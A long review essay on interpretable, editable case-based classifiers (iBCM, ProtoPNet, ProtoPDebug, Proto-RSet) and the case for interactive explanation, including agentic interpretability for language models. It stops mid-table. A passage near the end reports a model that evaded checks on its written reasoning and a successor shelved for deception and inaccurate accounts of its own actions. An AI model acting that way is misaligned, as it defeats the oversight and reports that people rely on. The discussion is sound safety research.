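Kim reports that 12 of the 15 results were significant. Eight of the results in the table are significant, so the four unpublished ones must be too. If the teachers had no preference, we would expect fewer than one significant result in 15, so chance is a poor explanation for 12. However, the 12 results are not independent, because a teacher who likes a tool will probably also call it helpful and say that she did well with it, and several of the questions are almost the same.

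The exception is the question about how many types of submission the teachers had seen. They said that iBCM had helped them discover different types, but they did not clearly report having seen more. The question about the number of types is closer to a factual one, because it is about what a teacher found rather than how she felt about the tool. With only twelve teachers, the study could have missed a real difference, but it gives little reason to think that those who used iBCM found more types.

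The teachers did not clearly feel more productive either, possibly because they had to wait while iBCM recalculated after each correction. The other tool's groupings were ready in advance.

Kim writes that the teachers "strongly agreed" that iBCM gave them better support but, as with the shapes, a small *p*-value doesn't show a strong effect. The *p*-value would be about 0.0005 even if all twelve had chosen the answer just above neutral, and the thesis doesn't report the average answers. Each teacher completed the survey twice, and it is unclear whether Kim analysed 12 sets of answers or 24. Treating the 24 surveys as if they came from different people would make the *p*-values too small. In her concluding chapter, Kim claims only a "subjective benefit", which describes these results more fairly.

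### Skimming and reading

The teachers' lists of discoveries could have provided more objective evidence if someone had counted the approaches on each list and checked them against the students' programs. But the results in Kim's thesis come entirely from the survey, and she doesn't report how long or accurate the lists were.

The teachers' comments suggest that such a check might have produced a mixed result. One teacher wrote of the version without corrections, "I had fewer insights (but I was more sure of them)". Another said that this version forced her to look through all the groups and read the code properly instead of skimming it. A teacher who praised iBCM liked it partly because she could skim the rest of each group for small differences once she had found representative examples.

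Skimming is sensible if the groups are good, because it saves the teacher from reading the same solution many times. But a teacher who has chosen the prototype and important features herself may expect the group to match them, and so overlook a program that doesn't. Other teachers disliked giving up control. One never used the button for new groupings because she could not influence the result, so she was comparing iBCM with a fixed set of groups.

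## How later case-based classifiers can be inspected and edited

Several later case-based methods are classifiers, so we can count how many predictions a correction improves and how many it makes worse, which we couldn't do with the teachers' groupings. The editable classifiers differ mainly in how much of the model they refit after a correction.

### Predicting from parts of past patients

BCM needs a separate classifier to predict a label, so its prototypes do not explain the prediction. Bayesian Patchworks, which Moghaddass and Rudin designed for medical records, predicts the label directly from past cases. It treats each new patient as a combination of parts of past patients. For example, a new patient might have a heart condition like one past patient's and a hip injury like another's.

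The program has a fixed pool of past patients. For a new patient *i* and each past patient *b*, it estimates two kinds of hidden variable:

- *z(i,b)* is 1 if *b* is a "neighbour" of *i*, and 0 otherwise.
- *w(i,b,j)* is 1 if feature *j* of that neighbour matters for *i*, and 0 otherwise.

Neighbours then affect the new patient through pseudo-counts, as prototypes do in BCM. The pseudo-count for a diagnosis is

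μ₀ + μ × (number of neighbours with that diagnosis).

Moghaddass and Rudin set μ₀ to 0.001 and μ to 1, so each neighbour in effect gets one vote. If three neighbours had heart disease and one did not, the new patient's estimated chance of heart disease is 3.001/4.002, or about 0.75. In a second version, a neighbour gets one vote for each relevant feature, so a past patient with five relevant features has five times the influence of a patient with one.

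A BCM subspace applies to a whole group, but in this method a past patient's blood pressure may matter for one new patient and not for another. This flexibility made little difference to accuracy. The second version was right for 84 per cent of the heart patients and 79 per cent of the breast cancer patients, compared with 82 and 77 per cent for BCM at its best settings. The differences are about five patients out of 274 and three out of 162. BCM was more accurate on hospital readmissions, at 77.3 per cent compared with 75.4. Moghaddass and Rudin claim only that their method predicts about as well as others, and they offer interpretability as the reason to choose it.

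Moghaddass and Rudin argue that their model's neighbours are easier to read than BCM's mixture weights, because each neighbour is a particular past patient. But the published settings use a pool of 80 and a prior probability of 0.5 for each, which gives a prior expectation of about 40 neighbours per patient, and the printed examples show only the top four. If three of those four had heart disease but 25 of all 40 did not, the display would suggest heart disease, while an equal vote among all 40 would predict no heart disease.

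Moghaddass and Rudin describe no way for a doctor to correct the neighbours. One would be easy to add. The doctor could remove a misleading case by setting its *z* to 0, and the program could then recount the votes. With 40 votes, though, a single correction would rarely matter. If 22 of the 40 neighbours had heart disease, removing one of those 22 would lower the estimate from 55 to 54 per cent.

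### Comparing parts of images

Bayesian Patchworks, like BCM, needs a table of features. A photograph offers only pixels, and a pixel that shows a bird's wing in one picture may show sky in the next. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced a neural network called ProtoPNet that learns its own features and compares parts of a picture with parts of earlier ones. To identify the species of a bird, it takes four steps:

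1. A convolutional neural network, the standard type for images, converts the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. Each patch becomes a list of between 128 and 512 numbers.
2. The program measures the squared distance *d²* between each patch and each prototype, which is a list of the same length. It converts the distance to a similarity score, ln[(*d²* + 1)/(*d²* + ε)], where ε is a small constant.
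3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and converts the totals to probabilities.

If ε is 0.0001, a patch identical to the prototype scores 9.2, one at a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and one at a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. In an example from the paper, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.5 for a prototype of that species' head and 4.4 for a prototype of its wing. With weights of 1, these two prototypes add 10.9 to the total for red-bellied woodpecker.

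Training has three stages. The program first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each training photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own species and no patch close to a prototype of another species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real photograph of the same species, so each prototype comes from an actual case, as in BCM. Finally, it fits the weights in step 4 and pushes those that link a prototype to other species towards zero.

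Chen and colleagues gave each of 200 species ten prototypes and tried six underlying networks. Accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same network without prototypes. So prototypes need not reduce accuracy much, and in these classifiers they are part of the calculation that produces the prediction.

They can also reveal mistakes, such as a prototype that shows only background. Chen and colleagues found that the patches closest to a background prototype usually come from several species, so a program can remove such prototypes. The program would miss backgrounds that appear with only one species, such as open sea behind a seabird, so a person has to look for those.

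### Forbidding a prototype and retraining

Deleting a bad prototype and retraining the network may not help, because the network can learn it again. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with ProtoPDebug, a program that records what the user rejects. It shows her each prototype with the training images that match it best. If the prototype represents something irrelevant, she marks it, and the program adds that piece of the image to a list of forbidden parts. She can forbid a part for one class or for all of them, so snow might count as evidence of winter but not of a wolf. She can also mark good parts to keep.

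The program then retrains the network to minimise

ordinary loss + λ₁ × (highest similarity to a forbidden part) − λ₂ × (lowest similarity to a part worth keeping),

where the loss measures how badly the network fits the training data, and the program averages the two similarities over the classes. The user inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until she finds nothing to forbid.

Bontempelli and colleagues first wrote the user's feedback as a condition that the network had to meet, but replaced it with these penalties because they are easier to optimise. The penalties don't guarantee that the edit will take effect. The network can keep using a forbidden part if doing so reduces the ordinary loss enough, much as strong evidence can outweigh a "somewhat confident" user in iBCM.

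A controlled test of ProtoPDebug used images of five bird species, with a coloured square added to every training image of three of them. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned to rely on the squares and did badly on the test images, which had none. With one correction per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained on clean images. A rival method, in which annotators mark the relevant pixels of each image, did worse even when every training image was marked. Unlike a pixel mark, which applies to one image, a ProtoPDebug correction forbids a square wherever it appears.

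Natural backgrounds were harder. On the five species whose backgrounds misled the network most, the average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. Four species improved and one got slightly worse. New problems also appeared as old ones went away. For example, after the user had forbidden some branches, the network began to use a chain.

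The largest gain was on chest X-rays, where F1 for detecting COVID-19 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 on images from collections not used in training. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, so if the figures refer to the positive class, 0.54 is only slightly above the 0.51 that a program would score by calling every patient positive. The corrections evidently removed something harmful, but they did not produce a good test for COVID-19.

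### Choosing among equally accurate models

Retraining is slow, and each round may need a machine learning expert as well as someone who knows the subject. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) instead prepare a large set of good models in advance and let the user narrow it down. A Rashomon set contains all the models of some type whose loss is below a chosen limit. Their program, Proto-RSet, starts from one trained ProtoPNet, keeps its network and prototypes fixed, and varies only the weights in step 4. Each prototype can count only in favour of its own class.

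If *w\** is the list of weights with the lowest loss, the loss of any other list *w* is approximately

loss(*w\**) + ½ (*w* − *w\**)ᵀ *H* (*w* − *w\**).

The table *H* records how quickly the loss rises as the weights change, singly and in pairs. The models whose loss is below the limit form an ellipsoid around *w\**. To remove a prototype, the program keeps only the slice of the ellipsoid in which that prototype's weight is zero. If the slice is empty, the program reports that every sufficiently good model needs the prototype.

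Suppose a class has two prototypes, each with a best weight of 1, and the loss may rise by at most 0.02. The prototypes show similar wings and respond to the same photographs, so the entries of *H* are 0.10 for each weight and 0.08 for the pair. Setting the first weight to 0 and leaving the second at 1 raises the loss by 0.05, which exceeds the limit. If the second weight rises to 1.8 to compensate, the loss rises by only 0.018, so the user can remove the first prototype. If the two had responded to unrelated photographs, the entry for the pair would be 0, no change to the second weight would help, and the program would report that the first prototype cannot be removed.

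Once the program accepts a removal, the prototype's weight is exactly zero. The guarantee about accuracy is weaker, because it covers the loss on the training data and relies on an approximation. Still, in tests on images of birds, cars and dogs, removing up to 100 random prototypes left accuracy on new images the same or slightly higher, and each removal took a few seconds at most. A simpler method, which sets the weight to zero and refits all the others, was also accurate but much slower, so the main advantages of Proto-RSet are its speed and its warnings.

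Donnelly and colleagues also tested it with 31 people recruited online. They added coloured squares to the training images of 100 bird species, trained a network, and asked participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. They then applied other methods to the prototypes each participant had removed. The accuracy figures are averages with standard deviations.

| Method | Minutes of computing | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
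|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Setting the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Penalising the weights and refitting | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

ProtoPDebug had the best average, but its results varied so much that a user could easily end up with a far worse model. Penalising the weights reduced accuracy no more than Proto-RSet did, but the prototypes it was meant to remove kept some influence.

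Participants took 33.6 minutes on average, so they spent nearly all the time looking at pictures. They removed 81 prototypes on average, with a standard deviation of 45. That is a wide spread for people who had the same instructions and initial network and were looking for bright squares. Some must have missed many of the bad prototypes or removed many good ones. Natural faults, such as a typical background, would presumably be harder to find.

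Donnelly and colleagues then edited a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Of its 21 prototypes, ten either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. The program reported that the tenth had to be kept, and when the team removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent.

They present this as the program protecting a user from an unreasonable request. But the prototype seemed to have nothing to do with the lesion, and a doctor may be right to reject it even if the network depends on it. A network that relies on a quirk of one hospital's photographs will lose accuracy on those photographs when someone removes the prototype that captures the quirk. The warning shows that the edit would reduce accuracy on the available data, which could mean the user is wrong or the whole network needs replacing.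 Donnelly and colleagues offer a middle way, in which the program draws new candidate prototypes at random from the training images, recomputes the set in minutes, and reapplies the user's earlier choices.

### Editing the stored cases

Two methods from 2026 let the user edit the cases more directly. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes a classifier in which each prototype carries labels for concepts that people can name. The user can correct a wrong label, delete a misleading prototype, or add a new one from an image. For a single prediction, she can also tell the program that part of an image matches a certain prototype, or that it doesn't match any. This last kind of edit always takes effect because it overrides the program's choice of prototype, but the user has to repeat it for the next image.

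*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes how an expert can correct detectors that look for defects, for example in manufactured parts. Such a detector stores features of normal images and raises an alarm when a new image is too far from all of them. In each round, the expert looks at one wrongly classified image and labels it "normal" or "defect". After a false alarm, the program adds features of that image to its memory without retraining the network, so similar images will be closer to a stored case.

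Of these methods, this is the closest to traditional case-based reasoning, which retains each new case for later use. It also has a risk that the other edits lack. If an unusual reflection caused the false alarm, the detector may now miss a scratch that looks like it. The procedure also picks the expert's image from those the detector got wrong, which requires knowing the right answers beforehand, so in a factory someone would have to find the mistakes first.

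### Whether people and networks see the same similarities

Users need to know what a prototype matches before they can edit it sensibly. Suppose a prototype shows a blue wing against blue water, and a user removes it because she thinks the network is matching the water. If the network is in fact responding to the colour of the wing, the model loses sound evidence even though the edit works as promised.

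Research on how people judge similarity gives general reasons to expect such misunderstandings. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea of similarity as distance in 1977, because people's judgements depend on context and on the direction of the comparison. Someone may think an ellipse is more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can predict human judgements very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. BCM's subspaces are a crude version of this weighting, while ProtoPNet measures distance in the same way for every prototype.

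*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested the problem on photographs of birds, with 50 participants in each study. (This Kim is not the one who developed BCM.) Participants rated how similar the matched parts looked, and the team compared their ratings with the networks' scores. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the ratings and scores were almost uncorrelated (0.06).

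The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. The rank correlations in two studies were −0.25 (*p* = 0.49) and −0.52 (*p* = 0.12), neither of them significant. The HIVE team was looking for a negative correlation, so −0.52 points towards agreement. The *p*-values are consistent with a calculation from only about ten data points, where a rank correlation has to reach roughly −0.65 to be significant. The test could easily have missed a real relationship, so it doesn't show that people and ProtoPNet disagree.

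The study also measured whether the explanations were useful. Participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation but without the name of the species, and chose the one they thought was correct. When the network's own prediction was right, they chose it 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree, and 71.2 per cent with GradCAM, a method that only highlights the important areas of the photograph. Guessing would give 25 per cent. When participants saw a single prediction from ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2 per cent of the correct ones and 53.6 per cent of the wrong ones, which suggests that people are unlikely to find all the prototypes that cause a network's mistakes.

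*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* criticizes HIVE for asking participants for fine-grained ratings of a vague concept, because such ratings vary greatly between people. It also argues that participants did not follow the network's actual reasoning, because HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class. The first objection is a good reason to distrust the correlations, but it doesn't affect the choice between four predictions. The second is harder to settle, because with the scores visible, participants could have picked the highest total without looking at the birds. Their success would then have been weak evidence that the matches made sense to them.

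Other replies try to make the matches clearer. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds explanations to the prototypes after training. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several image patches for each prototype instead of one, and reports comparable accuracy. If all the patches are the same shade of blue but only some show water, the user can work out that the colour matters. This would help with the blue wing, but it explains how the network measures similarity without bringing that measure closer to her own.

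Further training can also change which images the network treats as similar. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports training a general vision model on human-like similarity judgements. The model's similarities then had a rank correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings, compared with −0.12 for a model without this training. The image pairs were those on which the two models disagreed most, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary pairs. The same training might help ProtoPNet, but the experiment used no prototype networks.

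### Comparison with iBCM

| | iBCM | ProtoPDebug | Proto-RSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user edits | A group's prototype and important features | Image parts to forbid or keep | Which prototypes count |
| What the program refits | The groups, and the subspaces if she is only somewhat confident | The whole network | Only the final weights |
| Whether the edit holds | Yes, for features she is very confident about | Not guaranteed | Yes, if the program accepts it |
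| Effect on accuracy | Not measured | Higher on average, but unreliable | Almost none |

An iBCM user can specify which feature of a prototype matters, because each feature has a name and a check mark. Someone who edits a ProtoPNet can reject a picture of a blue wing but can't tell the network to keep the shape and ignore the colour. The mismatch in similarity is therefore a smaller problem for iBCM, as long as the features in its table are meaningful to the user. The image networks can work with photographs because they don't need such a table.

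iBCM reports a conflict with the data only after it has followed a very confident user, whereas Proto-RSet checks first and blocks the edit if the loss would rise too far. For someone who is sorting programs for her own use, iBCM's rule makes sense, because the grouping only has to suit her. For a diagnosis, an early warning is valuable, but a doctor who has good reason to distrust a prototype still needs a way to overrule it.

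## Why explanation might need to be interactive

A doctor who tries to remove a prototype in Proto-RSet may learn that every sufficiently accurate model needs it. She can't ask why, or which photographs the program would get wrong without it. The argument for interactive explanation is that people will always have further questions of this kind, and that a fixed explanation can't deal with all of them. It has four premises:

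- People differ in what they need to know about a model.
- A fixed explanation cannot answer the next question.
- Acting on a model exposes errors in the user's mental model, which is her internal picture of how the system behaves.
- Users know things that the data do not contain.

Querying a model leaves it unchanged, so a good reason to let people query it may not be a good reason to let them correct it. Each premise therefore needs checking against both querying and correcting.

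### People need different answers

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies small animals from a few features.

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
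|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture as a bee. "It has six legs" is a good explanation for someone who expected a spider, but it is useless to someone who expected a fly. The second person needs to hear about the stinger or the second pair of wings.

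A good answer also depends on what the listener already knows. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. Some believed the listener already knew about George's character, while others believed the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to choose a cause they thought the listener had not heard about. This shows that people tailor their explanations, but not that their listeners understood more as a result.

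A static explanation is enough for a small model, because it can give everyone all the information without tailoring. The table above has only 20 entries, and it covers every question about why the program chose one of the four animals over another. But the bird classifiers in the last section distinguish 200 species, which makes 19,900 pairs that someone might confuse, and nobody would read a sheet that covered them all.

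Irrelevant information can also weaken the effect of relevant information. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When participants also read irrelevant facts about him, their predictions became less extreme. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants knew that the facts were chosen at random, so people seem to assume that whatever they are shown is relevant. Some evidence favours fuller explanations, however. Miller also describes Kulesza and colleagues' study of song recommendations, in which the most accurate and complete explanations produced the best mental models, though they took more effort.

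A designer could also write several static explanations, such as one for doctors and one for patients. This works if the designer can predict what each group needs. Differences between people are therefore a reason for interaction only when their needs are hard to predict. Even then, they are a reason to let people query the classifier rather than change it, because someone who expected a fly needs a different answer from the same classifier.

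### One answer leads to another question

Miller continues the example with an invented dialogue. A user asks why the program labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and it replies that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. She asks how it knows there are eight, and it highlights them in the picture. She asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were spiders. She points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, and learns that the program only classifies arthropods.

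Each answer uses a different kind of information: the difference between two categories, the picture, the training data and the purpose of the program. Most static explanations cover only one or two of these. For example, a picture with the legs highlighted would not show her that the program can't recognise an octopus.

A designer could try to answer follow-up questions in advance. But if each answer leads to five possible questions, a written explanation that covers three rounds of follow-ups needs 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 answers, and each reader would use only four of them. A fixed explanation is therefore impractical for models that raise many different questions. The case for interaction is weaker for a simple model, or for a task where nearly everyone asks the same thing.

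With a static explanation, the designer also can't tell whether the reader has understood it. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed that an explainer should check by asking the listener new questions, because someone who can repeat an explanation may still be unable to apply it. His rules also let the explainer stop for practical reasons, since a listener could otherwise ask for further explanations forever.

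In the early 1990s, Alison Cawsey built a system that did some of this. Called EDGE, it explained complicated principles to students in a dialogue. It recorded what each student knew, based on her answers to its questions and her requests for clarification, and adapted its later explanations to fit. Miller suggests that researchers lost interest in dialogue when they moved from systems built on explicit rules to neural networks, where the hard part is simplifying the model at all. He adds that the evaluation of EDGE was anecdotal, so the system shows that such dialogues are possible but not that they work better.

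People differ from one another and ask follow-up questions, and both are reasons to let users query a model. None of the questions in the spider dialogue requires the program to change.

### Acting on a model as a test of understanding

In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues describe several systems that people teach through small, quick corrections. One is the Wekinator, which musicians use to create instruments played by gesture. A musician records some gestures and the sounds they should produce, and a neural network learns to produce sounds for other gestures. She then tries the instrument and adds or replaces examples. Students who used it learned to spot noise in their own examples, and some changed their goals to suit what the program could learn. A professional cellist discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought.

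These cases show that people learn from acting on a model, but what they learn isn't always about the model. The cellist corrected her picture of her own playing. The students are better evidence for the premise, because some of them found out that they had expected the wrong things from the program. Users of another system, Crayons, paint over parts of an image to teach a program which pixels belong to an object. Most said they concentrated on the parts it had got wrong. This helped them correct the program, but it doesn't show that they became better at predicting its mistakes.

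To find an error in her mental model, a user has to make a prediction and see it fail. She can often do this without changing the system. For example, she can query the Wekinator by playing a gesture, without retraining it. The user in the spider dialogue could ask what the program would call the same animal if it had six legs. Such queries have an advantage over corrections, because the system stays the same while she learns about it.

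A surprising result is harder to interpret after a correction. If iBCM's reset changes the members of a group that the user had left alone, she may think her correction caused the change when it was due to randomness in the sampler.

Even a predictable update can be confusing. Amershi and colleagues describe a text classifier, built by Kulesza and colleagues, that lets users ask why it put a message in one category instead of another. The explanation might be a bar graph showing that the classifier associates the word "job" more with news than with résumés, and a user who disagrees can adjust the bars. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate. But they had trouble choosing among thousands of words and understanding why a change to one word affected messages that seemed unrelated.

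This type of classifier multiplies the evidence from all the words in a message. Suppose "job" favours news over résumés by 3 to 1, and the user reverses this. An article about unemployment contains the word, and its other words favour news by 2 to 1. The correction changes the odds from 6 to 1 that the article is news to 3 to 2 that it is a résumé. Noticing this would teach the user something important about how the classifier works, but if she misses it, she won't know she has made the classifier worse.

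Acting on a model can therefore expose mistakes in a user's mental model, but a what-if query would usually do this more cleanly. The exception is a user who needs to know how the model responds to corrections, which she can learn only by making some. A teacher who plans to spend an hour regrouping her students' programs is one example.

### What users know and the data lack

The strongest reason to let users change a model is that they may know something it could not have learned. Amershi and colleagues give the example of a team that used clustering to classify proteins by their structure. The machine learning specialists showed their clusters to the biochemists, who told them, for example, that two proteins belonged apart or that a cluster was too small. The specialists then adjusted the settings and brought new clusters to the next meeting. This was so slow that Caruana and colleagues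 later developed algorithms that let people explore many clusterings in one sitting.

Sometimes the missing information is about the user's priorities. Losing a real email is usually worse than letting a spam email through, but the emails don't contain that information. ManiMatrix, a system by Kapoor and colleagues, shows users how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake and lets them ask for fewer of one kind. Querying the program couldn't replace this, because the information has to go from the user to the program.

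People also want to give more varied information than most programs accept. Stumpf and colleagues showed participants paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and invited them to correct the classifier's mistakes however they liked. Participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback, suggesting new features, changing the importance of existing ones and altering what the program extracted from the text.

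However, people can know what a program should do and still teach it the wrong thing through their feedback. People who train a program by rewarding and punishing it tend to give more rewards than punishments, and Knox and Stone found that this can teach the program to avoid its goal. In one of their tasks, users guided a simulated frog to water. If a user gives a net reward of one point per step, and the game ends at the water, a frog that arrives in five steps earns five points while one that wanders for twenty earns twenty. A program that maximises its total reward will learn to wander, even though the user meant the rewards to guide the frog to the water.

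This premise supports correction more than explanation. A biochemist can say that two proteins belong in different groups without knowing how the program grouped them, and a TINDER user can reject a grouping without any explanation. Explanation helps a user find where a correction is needed and then check whether the program applied it as she intended. Amershi and colleagues themselves conclude that more control and transparency don't automatically produce better systems.

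### Agentic interpretability

The fullest recent argument for explanation as a dialogue comes from Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. This is the same Kim who developed BCM. LLMs are large language models, programs that learn from text and can hold a conversation. The paper proposes using this ability to help people understand the models themselves. An approach counts as agentic interpretability if it has three properties:

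- The model takes the initiative. For example, it may clear up a misunderstanding that the user has not asked about.
- The explanation develops over many turns of conversation.
- The model forms a picture of what the user knows and gets wrong, and uses it to choose what to explain. This in turn helps her form a better mental model of it.

Kim and colleagues contrast interactive explanation with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a model's internal parts. They argue that a model without a picture of the user would have to guess what she needs or write very long answers. She would also have to repeat background information in every message, such as that she has never studied string theory.

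One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a chess program that plays better than any human. In conversation, it might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It could then set her puzzles slightly beyond her ability, answer her questions, and use quizzes to find out what she has missed. The quizzes would serve much the same purpose as Walton's test questions. The paper is a proposal and does not test such a system.

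Most of this is querying, because the user learns about the model without changing it. But Kim and colleagues also consider users who want to improve the model. The model might report that it understands a certain code base poorly, and the user could then supply the missing information by adding documentation to its instructions. She has less control over the effect than in iBCM, where starring a feature sets a particular variable, because nobody can predict exactly what an extra page of instructions will change.

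Taking the initiative is the most doubtful of the three properties. Miller warns that a system which explains every decision without being asked will become distracting as its users learn how it works. Cakmak and colleagues found a similar problem with a robot that constantly asked its teachers questions. The teachers found this annoying, and some said that they began to "turn their brain off". People preferred a version that asked only when the teacher invited questions, and it learned just as fast. The robot was asking for information rather than giving explanations, but the result suggests that users should be able to decide when the model starts an exchange. A good enough picture of the user might solve the problem, since the model could then predict when she needs no help.

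### What a conversation can miss

Kim and colleagues concede that a conversation may give an incomplete explanation, because it covers only what the user or the model brings up. If neither mentions an important behaviour, that behaviour stays hidden. They therefore recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses, such as checking whether a model has hidden goals.

Kim and colleagues also accept that a conversation leaves nothing that other people can examine. Two doctors looking at the same list of prototypes can argue about it, but if each has talked to a model for an hour, they may have heard different things. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a summary at the end, which the user could check and improve. This would help her remember the conversation and show it to colleagues. But two summaries could still differ because the users asked different questions, and a reader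 could not easily tell this from a real disagreement about the model.

Systems that accept corrections have a similar problem. If two teachers each correct iBCM, they can compare their prototypes and subspaces, but they will be looking at two different models. If people need to agree about one model, letting them query it is safer than letting each of them change it.

A model that knows what a user doesn't understand can use this to teach her or to mislead her. Kim and colleagues' most serious concession is that their approach may be the wrong tool for a deceptive model, but they regard current models as largely cooperative. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model to break safety restrictions, although it could evade checks on its written reasoning when testers told it to. Later that month the company shelved a successor, GPT-6.1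 Astra, which was more deceptive in tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Each model's cooperation therefore needs to be checked, using more than the model's own assurances.

### Whether a model's account of itself is true

A model can also give a false account of itself without deception. Researchers distinguish between a faithful explanation, which reflects how the model reached its answer, and a plausible one, which only sounds reasonable. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that models' explanations are often plausible but may have nothing to do with the computation behind the decision, and investigates whether training can fix this.

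One reason for doubt, given in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), is that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. Reports about a model's present state have a similar weakness. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes how a change of wording can alter statements such as "I'm uncertain" even when the state they are supposed to describe stays the same. Kim and colleagues agree that "models do not know why they behave as they do" and compare them to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to explain the grammar.

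The best evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a real patient who differs in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

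(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Five models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanations remove. For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. Scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

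But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

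These results show that self-explanations contain useful information, but not that models can observe their own computations. The same training shapes a model's answers and its explanations, so an explanation may agree with an answer without describing how the model reached it. The predictors were also language models, so it is unclear how far the scores apply to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and different tests can lead to different conclusions.

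iBCM avoids this problem. Its messages about important features come from the same probabilities that the sampler uses, so they can't be plausible stories about some other process. However, this is possible only because each of iBCM's variables has a meaning that a person can understand, such as whether colour matters to a group.

One could combine the two approaches by letting a language model answer questions about iBCM and requiring it to show the probabilities behind each answer. The user could then ask anything she liked and check the reply. Kim and colleagues propose a similar method for language models themselves, called "open-model surgery". Researchers would switch off or strengthen parts of a model while asking it to explain how its behaviour changes, then check its explanations against what they had altered. A deceptive model would find it hard to keep its explanations consistent.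 But an honest model that doesn't understand itself might contradict itself just as often, so the test could show that an explanation is false without showing whether the model was deceptive or mistaken.

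## Experiments on interactive explanation and human understanding

If the argument for interactive explanation is right, people who can query or correct a model should understand it better than people who only read about it. The iBCM studies didn't test this, because participants rated the results and the tools but never had to predict what the model would do. Controlled experiments on other systems come closer to testing it. Depending on the system, users could change the model's inputs, correct its reasons, explore a collection of its outputs or ask questions in a conversation. The comparison group's materials matter just as much, because a higher score may be due to information that the interactive version contains and the static one lacks.

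### Changing the inputs

The best evidence that querying helps comes from *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019). They asked 199 people online to work out how an algorithm judged applicants to a master's programme. The algorithm scored each applicant by a weighted sum of 15 attributes, then sorted the applicants into four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

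Each participant got one of five displays at random. The control group saw only a list of the attributes. Two groups used a static display to browse a fixed set of applicants and the algorithm's decisions. Two used an interactive display to change an applicant's attributes and see the resulting decision. One static and one interactive display also had a bar chart showing how much each attribute added to the total.

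A 12-question quiz then tested whether participants could predict the algorithm's behavior. For example, they had to say which of two changes would help an applicant more, or how the algorithm would classify someone. Three questions hid the name of an attribute, because most people would guess that better grades help even if they had learned nothing about the algorithm. The averages in the table are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

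| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static | 5.2 | 5.9 |
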